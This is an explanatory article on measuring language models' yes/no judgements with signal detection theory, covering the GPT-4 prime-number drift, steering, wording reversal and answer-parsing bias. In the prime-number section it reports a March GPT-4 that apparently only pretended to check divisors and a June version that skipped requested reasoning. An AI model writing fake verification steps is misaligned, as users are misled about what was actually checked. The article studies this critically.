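Balanced accuracy, ½(H + 1 − F), is the accuracy the model would have on a test with equal numbers of yes and no items. It gives each class the same weight, so it doesn't change with the base rate. It is also a rescaled version of Youden's J (H − F), which Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing judge models.

It does change with the criterion. The table below holds d′ at 1.37 and makes the model steadily more reluctant to say yes.

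| Criterion, c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Lower class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 12% | 73% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 38% | 5% | 67% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 1% | 60% | 21% |

Maniscalco and colleagues show that H − F peaks at c = 0, whatever the base rate. The curve is almost flat near the peak, so balanced accuracy barely changed in the developer's example, where the criterion moved from slightly below zero to slightly above it. A move from 0 to 1.5 would lower balanced accuracy by 15 points, and a tester who looked only at that score and assumed a neutral criterion would conclude that d′ had fallen from 1.37 to about 0.49.

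*ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that no single number avoids this problem, because every such measure implies its own ROC curve, made up of all the pairs of H and F that it scores as equal. Balanced accuracy, a rescaled H − F, implies straight lines, which did not fit the belief-bias data. d′ implies curved ones, which fit only if the two distributions are about equally wide.

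### The lower of the two class accuracies

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports the lower of the two class accuracies, called the "competence floor", as its main measure of ability. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts built from short arguments with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one, the premise is that Savir is probably going to be at the party, and the model has to judge whether it is true that Savir might be there. In a second form, the model has to judge whether the same conclusion is false, which reverses the correct answer. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it.

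A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of about 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered 54.8% of all questions correctly, which looks slightly better than guessing, but its floor was 0.095 because it answered yes to nearly everything. Only nine of the 29 models had floors above 0.5. Counting only the plain questions raised that number to just ten, so negated questions were not the main cause of the low floors.

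The researchers scored each model by its floor, the lower of its accuracies on yes items and no items, because the mean of the two can hide a strong leaning toward one answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had almost identical mean (balanced) accuracies of 69.3% and 69.2%. But Opus got 57% of yes items and 82% of no items right, while Sonnet got 74% and 64%, so their floors were 57% and 64%.

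A low floor is a good warning that a model favors one answer, but the floor is a poor measure of how well a model discriminates. The same averages give d′ values of about 1.08 for Opus and 1.01 for Sonnet, so Opus separated the items at least as well despite its lower floor. The difference is larger between Gemma 3 12B, which passed with 52% of yes items and 53% of no items correct (d′ of only 0.13), and GPT-5.4-mini, which failed with 46% and 80% (d′ of 0.72). Some of the 20 models that fell short may therefore have been usefully able to tell valid inferences from invalid ones, but strongly preferred one answer.

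The mix of items within each class also affects the score. Valid inferences outnumbered invalid ones in the benchmark. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of valid or invalid and plain or negated lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4 12B from 76.4% to 67.9%.

### A measured example from earthquake damage

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, to rate buildings photographed after earthquakes. The model describes the damage and then assigns a green, yellow or red label, where red means unsafe. Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were truly red. The model labelled only ten buildings red, and all ten labels were correct.

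Zhou then tried to make the model more likely to label buildings red. Zhou recorded the model's internal activity while it processed frightening and neutral scenes, none of them showing damaged buildings, and took the average difference between the two. When Zhou added half of that difference to the model's activity as it rated the buildings, the model now labelled 38 of them red. A random change of the same size had little effect.

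For comparison, Zhou kept the same model and lowered the probability threshold for a red label until the model also gave 38 red labels. The table treats red as "yes" and the other two labels as "no". The hits and false alarms are calculated from Zhou's reported rates, and the summary measures are calculated from those counts.

| | Original | Lower threshold | Altered activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 37) | 10 | 25 | 28 |
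| False alarms (of 28) | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 58.5% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.5% | 60.6% | 70.0% |
| Lower class accuracy | 27.0% | 53.6% | 64.3% |
| d′ | 1.52 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| c | +1.35 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Lowering the threshold raised accuracy by three points, raised F1 by more than half and doubled the lower of the two class accuracies, although lowering a threshold cannot improve discrimination. Altering the activity raised every summary measure except precision, but d′ fell. Zhou concludes that this change mainly moved the criterion and did not help the model tell unsafe buildings from the rest.

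The large shift in c is clear, but the fall in d′ is much less certain. The original d′ depends heavily on the log-linear correction because there were no false alarms among only 28 buildings. A single false alarm would have reduced it from 1.52 to 1.03, the same as after the change. Lowering only the threshold of the unaltered model also reduced its d′, to 0.53, so the equal-width assumption may not hold here, or the test may be too small. When both gave 38 red labels, the altered model found three more unsafe buildings than the unaltered model with the lower threshold, and raised three fewer false alarms. Zhou counts this as an advantage of the method, but the difference is too small to show whether discrimination changed.

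The shift in c came largely from a change in how the model described the buildings, which made it more likely to answer red. When Zhou altered the activity only while the model was describing the photographs, the hit rate rose 94% as much as before. Altering it only during the final rating, with the descriptions held fixed, produced 6% of the earlier rise.

The test's mix also made the change look better, since 57% of the buildings were red (unsafe). In a town where one building in ten is unsafe, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give the original model 93% accuracy and the altered one 65%. The town might still prefer the altered model, because the original misses 73% of the unsafe buildings.

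## The GPT-4 prime-number result of 2023

### Five hundred primes

When Chen and colleagues released the first version of their study in July 2023, many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse. Some suspected OpenAI of weakening the model to save on computing costs, which the company denied. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on four kinds of task.

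The headlines came from the mathematics task, a set of 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). The prompt told the model to think step by step before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, and it often helps because the model can build on working it has already written.

Between March and June, GPT-4's hit rate fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

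The primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), a study of how models defend their mistakes. Its researchers expected a model that wrongly called a prime composite (not prime) to invent a factorization to justify the answer, so they needed only primes. In another of their sets, about US senators, the correct answer was always no. Sets in which every question has the same correct answer are misleading when used to measure accuracy. *SCE* (2025), a study of ways to make model output more reliable, still used both the prime and senator sets.

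Some press coverage also misdescribed the test. Confino (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem …* that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked in March, as if the researchers had repeated one question. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. OpenAI acknowledged on 20 July that performance might have dropped on some tasks, although most of its measures had improved.

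### Five hundred hard composites

For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added the missing questions whose correct answer was "no". They tested the same four model versions on 500 composite numbers from the same range as the primes, 1,000 to 20,000. Each number was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not reject it by looking at its last digit or trying a few small divisors. Only about one in twenty composites in the range are of this kind.

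The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that these numbers were prime too, and the June version almost always answered that they were composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse change. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

If GPT-4's false-alarm rates on these numbers were close to its hit rates, its criterion moved from about −2 to about +2 between March and June while its d′ stayed near zero. Almost all of the 95-point fall in the headline score would then come from a change in the model's default answer.

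Matei Zaharia, another of the study's researchers, confirmed that the team was not accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also praised the team for making the experiments easy to reproduce, which allowed the two critics to test the composite numbers on the same snapshots.

### The revised test

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, keeping the 500 primes and adding 500 composites drawn uniformly from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The paper cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for similar findings on the models' response biases. The figures of 84% and 51% also appear in Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a version for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

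The revised paper tabulates each version's answers as percentages of all 1,000 questions. The hits and false alarms below are those percentages converted to counts, and d′ and c are calculated from them. A few responses gave no clear answer, and in the table they count as failures to say yes.

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 500 primes) | 488 | 12 | 74 | 434 |
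| False alarms (of 500 composites) | 147 | 1 | 78 | 151 |
| No clear answer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Hit rate, H | 97.6% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 86.8% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 29.4% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 30.2% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.52 | 0.90 | −0.03 | 1.64 |
| Criterion, c | −0.72 | +2.43 | +1.03 | −0.30 |

GPT-4's hit rates are the same as in the first version of the study, but GPT-3.5's March hit rate is 14.8%, twice the 7.4% first reported. The revised table also lists 7.4%, but as a share of all 1,000 questions. That share equals 74 primes, and the overall accuracy of 49.6% is correct only with that count. The paper also gives the share of numbers that the June GPT-4 called composite as 49.9% + 48.8% = 99.7%, but the correct sum is 98.7%.

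On this test GPT-4's criterion again rose, by more than three standard deviations. But d′ also fell, from 2.52 to 0.90, which did not happen with the hard composites. Both tests used the same snapshots and primes, so the results differ entirely because of the choice of "no" items. About two thirds of the composites in the range are even or end in 5, and a model can reject those from the last digit alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately removed them. Whether a model got worse at recognizing primes therefore depends on which numbers it must distinguish the primes from.

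### How far to trust the fall in d′

The June value of d′ depends heavily on a single false alarm. With two false alarms it would have been 0.67, and with none, the log-linear correction would have given 1.13. The split of 12 hits to one false alarm is probably not luck, since a model whose answers didn't depend on the number would produce a split that uneven only about once in 300 times. The June answers therefore still show some ability to tell primes from composites, but 13 yes answers are too few to measure it well.

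The equal-width assumption is also doubtful here. The composites ranged from even numbers to products of two large primes, so the evidence probably varied more across them than across the primes. If the spread was about 1.7 times as large for the composites, both GPT-4 results would lie on one ROC curve, and a change in threshold alone could explain them.

A simpler assumption raises the same doubt. Suppose the June version still recognized that every number that was even or ended in 5 was composite, and scattered its 13 yes answers at random over the rest, about 500 primes and 163 composites. On average three of them would fall on composites, but about 13% of the time, at most one would. The June version may therefore have kept this ability and changed only its default answer for the other numbers.

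The difference would have been small for a user, because a version that answers no to 987 of 1,000 questions conveys very little, even if it could do better under another prompt. The answers did distinguish primes from composites less well, apparently because the June version had stopped writing out any steps, although the prompt still asked for them. Its answers averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", compared with 638 for the March GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change as well.

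### Whether the March version really checked

The two groups disagreed about the value of the longer March answers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in most cases the models only pretended to check for divisors. When asked about 19997, the March GPT-4 correctly listed the primes up to 139 that it needed to try, then asserted that none of them divided the number without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that the line between checking and pretending is unclear, since a model might go through the divisors one by one without showing any remainders.

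Chen and colleagues replied after examining the transcripts more closely. They picked eight numbers at random, read the March version's working on each, and judged the logic mostly sound, with the correct conclusion in seven cases. When they asked about 19997 again, the model wrote out a quotient for every divisor it tried. It did the same for 2647 and reached the right answer despite one error, giving 2647/7 as 377.857 instead of 378.142.

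Their eighth case, 4323 (3 × 11 × 131), is more revealing. The model wrote that 4323 divided by 3 is "1441 with a remainder", although 1441 is exact. Chen and colleagues describe this as a calculation error in otherwise correct logic. A few lines later the model made the same mistake with 11, giving the exact quotient of 393 and again adding "with a remainder". It attached that phrase to every divisor on its list and concluded that 4323 was prime, which looks more like completing a pattern than testing for divisibility.

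Eight transcripts are too few to establish what happened on 1,000 questions, but the overall counts help. A program that uses only the last digit, answering no to even numbers and numbers ending in 5 and yes to everything else, would be right on every prime and about 67% of the composites. Its expected accuracy would be 83.7%, and the March GPT-4 scored 84.0%. Only about 27 of the 500 composites would have had no factor below 30, so most of the 147 composites it called prime must have had a small factor that a few correct divisions would have found.

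Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5, and showed it rejecting 16450 and 9175 on those grounds. The model also answered yes to nearly all hard composites. Together with the counts, this suggests that the March version checked for the easiest factors and otherwise answered yes by default, though it does not prove that the model used only the last digit. The divisions it wrote out were sometimes real arithmetic, but they seem to have had little influence on its answer.

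### What the written steps were worth

Even so, the reasoning steps made a large difference to the score. Chen and colleagues also asked the same questions without requesting reasoning, and the table compares accuracy under the two prompts.

| | Answer only | Step by step | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
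| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

One revision of the paper gave different step-by-step figures for two of these versions, 49.6% for the June GPT-4 and 56.8% for the March GPT-3.5. Those figures did not match the overall accuracies in the same paper, whereas the figures above do.

Between March and June, GPT-4's score fell by 33 points when it was asked to reason and by about 9 when it was asked for a bare answer. Most of the loss on the revised test therefore coincided with GPT-4 no longer writing out its steps. A plausible reason is that the steps usually began by checking whether the number was even, and a model that answers immediately may skip that check.

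The remaining gap of 9 points is harder to interpret because the paper gives only accuracies for the answer-only prompt. A score of 59.6% on a balanced test could come from a neutral model with a d′ of 0.49, or from a very reluctant one with a hit rate of 20%, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and a d′ of 1.57.

GPT-3.5's improvement has a different explanation. In March the model tended to write "[No]" first and reason afterwards, sometimes concluding that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted the initial answer, so they scored these responses as wrong. In June the model reasoned first and answered last. The March d′ of about zero therefore describes answers given before any reasoning, and the rise to 1.64 came at least partly from this change in order. Leaving out the 46 unclear responses would raise the June d′ to about 1.8.

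Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this explained several of the changes they saw. One test asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets, but it began the word with a capital letter, which the strict scoring counted as a failure, so a small change in formatting looked like a collapse in performance.

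The programming test is a clearer example. GPT-4's share of accepted programs fell from 52% to 10% in the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the study did not check whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text around the code and checked it, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%.

Skipping requested reasoning is a more serious failure than adding a capital letter, because it can lead to a wrong answer. But before concluding that the model had lost the ability, a developer would need to try other ways of getting it to write out its working.

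### Counting happy numbers

The revised paper shows the same change in a second mathematics task, which does not use yes/no questions. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen and colleagues wrote 500 questions, each asking how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, and again asked the models to think step by step.

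Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average length of its answers fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10. GPT-3.5's accuracy improved from 30.6% to 48.2%. When the prompt did not request reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version was no worse than the March version when neither wrote out any working, which again suggests that the missing steps caused the drop.

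Without its working, GPT-4 defaulted to "1" in June, giving that answer to about 74% of the questions, whatever the interval. Since 1 was the correct count for about a third of the questions, a program that always answered "1" would have scored about 33%, almost as much as GPT-4's 35.2%.

The formulas for d′ and c do not apply directly to a task with many possible answers. A tester can still look for a default by counting how often each answer occurs and comparing the model's score with the score from always giving its most common answer. Unlike with the 500 primes, the correct answer in this task varied between questions, so the comparison would have revealed the problem immediately.

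### Judging political statements

In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) also found a drop in accuracy between the same two GPT-4 snapshots, this time in telling true political statements from false ones. They used LIAR, a collection of short statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, and grouped the ratings into true and false. They told GPT-4 to answer 1 or 0 without any explanation. The March version labelled 66.5% of the statements correctly and the June version 56.0%.

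The test set contained 1,267 statements, of which 714, or 56.4%, counted as true. A program that labelled every statement true would therefore have scored 56.4%, slightly more than the June version of GPT-4. The June version may have defaulted to "true" and barely distinguished true statements from false ones.

But very different behaviour can produce the same score. A version that labelled 56% of the true statements and 44% of the false ones as true would also score 56.0%, with a d′ of 0.30. So would a version that labelled 25% of the true statements and 4% of the false ones as true, with a d′ of about 1.1. The March version's 66.5% corresponds to a d′ of 0.85 if it had no bias towards either label. The June version could therefore have been worse at the task, or better at it but much more biased towards labelling statements false.

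Choosing between these possibilities requires the June version's accuracy on true statements and on false statements separately. Pelrine and colleagues reported only its overall accuracy, so readers cannot calculate d′ and c from the published figures.

The team also asked GPT-4 to rate each statement from 0 to 100. The best cut-off for calling a statement true was 71 rather than 50, because the model leaned toward "true" compared with PolitiFact's labels. Raising the cut-off improved accuracy from 64.9% to 68.2%. Graded answers like these from both snapshots would have let a tester compare their AUCs.

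Pelrine and colleagues suspected that the demand for an immediate 0 or 1 made the results brittle. They found the opposite ranking when they tested the snapshots on newer statements and supplied PolitiFact's article about each one with the verdict removed. The June version's F1, averaged over the labels, was 90.6, compared with 78.7 for the March version. That result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of judgement. The drop on bare statements could still reflect weaker recall of political facts, a new default answer, or both.

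## Designing tests that a fixed answer cannot pass

If the original prime-number test had included as many composites as primes, a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%. Using equal numbers of yes and no items removes most of the reward for a fixed answer, but it doesn't make the two kinds of item comparable. The March version of GPT-4, for example, separated primes from ordinary composites far better than from composites with no small factors.

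Questions whose correct answer is "no" should be as hard as those whose correct answer is "yes", and should look like them. If the true statements in a test tend to be longer than the false ones, a model can score well by using length to choose its answers. Testers can prevent this by writing items in pairs that differ in one detail. Some of the yes/no questions in *RBCorr* are paired this way. One pair asks whether 2 plus 4 equals 6 and whether it equals 4. Another asks whether an iguana basks in the sun and whether a trolley does.

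A third set varies two details. Chao is making Yan's job either easier or harder, and the question is either "Is Chao helping Yan?" or "Is Chao hindering Yan?" Two of the four resulting items have the answer yes and two have the answer no. A model that uses only the first sentence or only the question gets two right. A model could still get all four right with a shortcut, which is to answer yes whenever the key words in the sentence and the question are both positive or both negative.

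### Scoring pairs together

If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, a fixed answer scores 0%. A model that ignores the content and says yes at random with probability *q* gets *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's 400 questions had come as 200 pairs, and each model's two answers within a pair were independent. The same hit and false-alarm rates would then give these counts:

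| Answers to the pair | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 109 |
| Yes to both | 48 | 21 |
| No to both | 28 | 59 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 11 |

The pair score hardly changes, but the new version answers no to both items far more often. All four counts are worth publishing. The share of pairs with both answers right, minus the share with both wrong, equals H − F. The share with two yes answers, minus the share with two no answers, equals H + F − 1, and its sign shows whether the model leans toward yes or no.

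The pair score alone still mixes ability with bias. If d′ stays at 1.37 and answers are independent, the score falls from 57% for a neutral model to 36% when c is 1.0 and 20% when c is 1.5. Random answers can score higher than 20%, even though the model still distinguishes the items as well as before.

The two answers are rarely independent, because the items share most of their text. Given the old version's hit and false-alarm rates, its pair score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the score can change between versions even when H and F stay the same.

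### Asking which of two

A person shown very dim lights one at a time may truthfully say "no" whenever an experimenter asks whether there was a light. If the experimenter instead shows a light at either the top or the bottom of a screen and asks where it was, the same person may be right much more often than chance. Psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice. With a language model, a tester can put a true statement and a false one in the same prompt and ask which is true.

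In the equal-width model, the evidence for the yes item is higher by d′ on average. The difference between two independent amounts of evidence, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. The model chooses correctly when this difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). Therefore:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A model that is right 83% of the time has a d′ of 1.35. Reluctance to say yes affects both statements equally, so it cancels out.

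A preference for the first or second statement does not cancel out, so each pair should appear in both orders. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when the true statement comes first and 60% when it comes second. Averaging the two accuracies gives 77.5% and a d′ of 1.07, which is too low for the same reason as the value from pooling strict and lenient people. Converting each accuracy to a z-score, averaging the z-scores, and multiplying by √2 gives 1.34.

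Forced choice cannot replace a yes/no test. It removes the criterion, so it cannot show that a new version has become more reluctant to say yes. A bank that checks one payment at a time also has no second payment to compare. The formula assumes that the evidence for the two items is independent. When the items share most of their wording, whatever they have in common cancels out, and comparing them becomes easier than judging either one alone. If the correlation between the two items' evidence is 0.5, the formula gives a d′ about 41% higher than the yes/no test would.

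### Reversing the question

A model with a high criterion may need more evidence before it accepts a claim, or it may just avoid the word "yes". Reversing the question separates these explanations. In the developer's test, the model answers whether a statement follows from a passage. If the question is instead whether the statement fails to follow, a model that judges that the statement does follow must answer "no".

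Let *t* be the evidence the model needs to accept that the statement follows, and let *b* be its reluctance to say yes. In the original form, accepting the statement means saying yes, so the measured threshold is *t* + *b*. In the reversed form, accepting it means saying no, so the measured threshold is *t* − *b*. Half the sum of the two gives the threshold on the evidence, and half the difference gives the preference for a word:

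½[(*t* + *b*) + (*t* − *b*)] = *t*

½[(*t* + *b*) − (*t* − *b*)] = *b*

The same arithmetic works for c if d′ is equal in both forms. The developer's new version had a c of +0.30 in the original form. Suppose that in the reversed form it accepts 158 of the 200 statements that follow and 58 of the 200 that don't, which gives a c of −0.13. Half the sum of the two values is 0.09 and half the difference is 0.22, so most of the apparent caution was a bias against answering yes. If the reversed form had also given +0.30, the word preference would be zero and the caution would reflect a stricter standard of evidence.

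The method fails if the model misreads the negation, so a tester should first check that d′ is similar in both forms. Reversal also does not remove a preference for an answer's position, because most prompts list "yes" before "no". Huang found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave consistent answers to a moral question and its reversal only 15% of the time when the prompt listed "yes" first, but 75% when it listed "no" first.

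### Word, position and verdict in moral dilemmas

Huang asked models whether they approved of or opposed a course of action, and also varied whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first. The questions covered 20 moral dilemmas, each with a course of action that breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

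The bias is the probability that the model favours a course of action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" endorses it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, this was −0.91 with "yes" listed first and about −0.48 with "no" listed first. Half the sum of these values is −0.70, which measures the model's preference for the word "no", and half the difference is −0.21, which measures its preference for whichever option came last.

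In both orders, saying "no" still means rejecting what the question proposes. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter meant yes. Huang calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer "verdict attachment".

Huang repeated the experiment on three models, all with reasoning off, using a fuller wording that asked two complete questions about opposite courses of action instead of changing only the verb. In the table, the arrows run from the approve/oppose wording to the fuller one, and the first column of results is the sum of the next two.

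| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.96 | −0.70 → −0.85 | −0.21 → −0.11 | +0.04 → −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.94 | −0.40 → −0.58 | −0.33 → −0.36 | +0.03 → −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.35 | −0.03 → −0.29 | −0.05 → −0.06 | +0.42 → +0.13 |

Under the approve/oppose wording, GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed an ordinary reversal test, yet its verdict attachment was the largest in the study. Under the fuller wording, that attachment shrank to a level that chance could explain, and a lean toward "no" appeared. Neither way of reversing a question produces an exact opposite, so these figures depend on the wording as well as the model. A comparison of two versions therefore needs to reverse the questions in the same way for both, and preferably in more than one way.

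They also need the same reasoning setting. Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason moved its bias 0.70 closer to zero. With more reasoning, Luna's overall bias barely changed, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Matching the settings by name is not enough, because Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of calls at its "low" setting.

Easy items can hide a model's preference for a word or position. Huang modelled the probability of favouring a course as σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's opinion of the course, θ, runs from −1 to +1, and Huang estimated it from separate ratings of how acceptable each course was. The preference is *m*, and *s* sets how gradually the answer changes with the opinion. If *m* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, a model with no opinion (θ = 0) has an 88% probability of favouring the course under one wording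 and 12% under the other. For a model that strongly favours the course (θ = 1), the probabilities are 99.9% and 95%.

Gemini 3 Flash showed very little bias on average, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. The fitted model suggested that it had large preferences for "no" and for the option listed first. A new version with firmer opinions could likewise look less biased even if its preference for a word had not changed.

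Another design, used by Huang, drops answer codes and lets models state their decisions in their own words, which a second model then classifies. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and neither classified a clear decision as its opposite. The median correlation between the results and the ratings was 0.87. This makes free text a useful check on a yes/no result, although it adds another model to the measurement.

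### A lean toward "no", recounted

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* is also relevant to reversed wording. It used legal texts in English, German and Polish to test whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements, and concluded that in English they instead lean toward answering "no", whether that signals agreement or disagreement.

The study's prompts included "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and a neutral choice between "valid" (option A) and "void" (option B). Every model answered "no" to the agree wording more often than it chose option B in the neutral prompt, and all but one did the same with the disagree wording.

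That comparison works for the agree question, where "no" means B, but in the disagree question "no" means A. When the English options were neutral, Llama-3.1-8B chose A 2,915 times and B 479 times. If its opinions had stayed the same, it would have answered no to the disagree question 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. The published figure is a 190% increase because it compares 1,390 with 479, the number of B choices.

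A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of the agree and disagree questions in each pair, so its yes rates for the two should add up to 100%. The rates below come from the study's counts for 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
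| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the models answered yes to both questions more often than no to both, and GPT-4o did each about equally often. In Polish, all five sums exceed 100%. These counts don't support a general preference for the word "no". Because every prompt listed "Yes" first, the extra yes answers could reflect a preference for the first option rather than for the word "yes".

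The shift away from option A is reliable, since it appeared in all five models under both the agree and the disagree wording. Plain yes/no questions had already produced the same shift in English. The models may have been reluctant to endorse whatever the question proposed. Alternatively, the neutral prompt may have led them to choose A more often by always listing it first, which swapping the order would have revealed.

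### Correcting the answers afterwards

*RBCorr* leaves the test unchanged and adjusts the model's scores. For each question, the tester records the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The tester then averages each over about 100 calibration questions, half with the answer yes and half no, and subtracts each average from that option's scores on the other questions. The corrected answer is the option with the higher adjusted score.

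This is the same as moving the threshold for answering "yes". The threshold applies to the logit margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the correction moves it from zero to the calibration average. In the equal-width model, that average lies midway between the yes items and the no items, so the correction sets c to about 0 and leaves AUC unchanged. The calibration set has to be balanced, because if 80% of it were yes items, a model with a d′ of 1.37 would end up with a c of about +0.41.

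The researchers tested the method on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on four balanced sets of yes/no questions.

| Questions | Base, raw | Tuned, raw | Base, corrected | Tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
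| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |

Instruction tuning raised the raw reading comprehension score by almost 28 points, but the gap is less than one point after correcting for response bias. The base model gave the same answer to 91% of the reading questions. On a balanced test, those answers could contribute at most 50 points, so to reach 59%, the model must have been right nearly every time it gave the other answer. This means it could distinguish the cases well despite a strong bias toward one answer.

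The raw score estimates how often someone who uses this prompt will get a right answer on a similar mix of questions. The corrected score estimates how often the model would be right with a neutral threshold, which ordinary users don't get. A developer needs the raw score to decide whether to release a model, and both scores to find out why the raw score fell. If the correction closes most of the gap between two versions, a change in the threshold was probably the main cause.

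Each version needs its own calibration. When the researchers applied one model's correction to another model in the same family, only 10% of the transfers kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. Transfers between prompts met this standard just as rarely, and transfers between datasets met it 22% of the time. Using the old version's correction on the new one could therefore create a spurious difference between them.

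The method also needs log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and it does not show whether a bias comes from the word, its position or reluctance to accept the claim. A related method, batch calibration, instead subtracts the average over the test questions, which do not need labels. If the correct answer to most of those questions is yes, however, it will push the threshold too high.

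### Scoring programs that favour one answer

A balanced test can still give a biased result if the program that reads the answers favours one of them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied yes/no judgments about computer code, online comments and meals. Many models wrote a sentence or more, so a program had to identify which answer they meant. The first program had 12 patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes". Some "no" patterns were broad, such as the word "avoid", while the "yes" patterns required specific phrases such as "this is a healthy". At each fallback step, the program checked for "no" first, so it tended to count hedged answers as "no".

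Temkit replaced it with a program that treated both answers alike and rescored about 76,000 stored responses. The new program changed 1,643 of them (roughly 2%) from "no" to "yes", and the measured effect under study grew by about a fifth. Even a 2% overall error could distort a comparison between versions. If the newer version wrote more hedged answers, it would be misscored more often and would appear to say "no" more often because its style had changed.

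Discarding unclear answers can also distort a comparison. Even the improved program could not read 22% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.05% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Huang's study, a strict program rejected 2,400 of 6,912 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. All but one were readable, but the model had put the answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the formatting. The program could read more of the answers on dilemmas where the model strongly favoured one option, so the rejected answers came disproportionately from close calls, where response bias has the most effect. A tester should therefore report the share of unreadable answers for each version and read a sample of them.

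### Earlier answers in the same conversation

To save money, some testers run many items through one conversation, so the model's earlier answers are in its context when it judges the next item. Temkit compared this with a fresh conversation for each item, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The shared conversations contained 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

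In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from its answer in a fresh conversation. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty. On average, answers shifted about three times as much on items where the model's answers already varied in fresh conversations as on items where it always gave the same answer.
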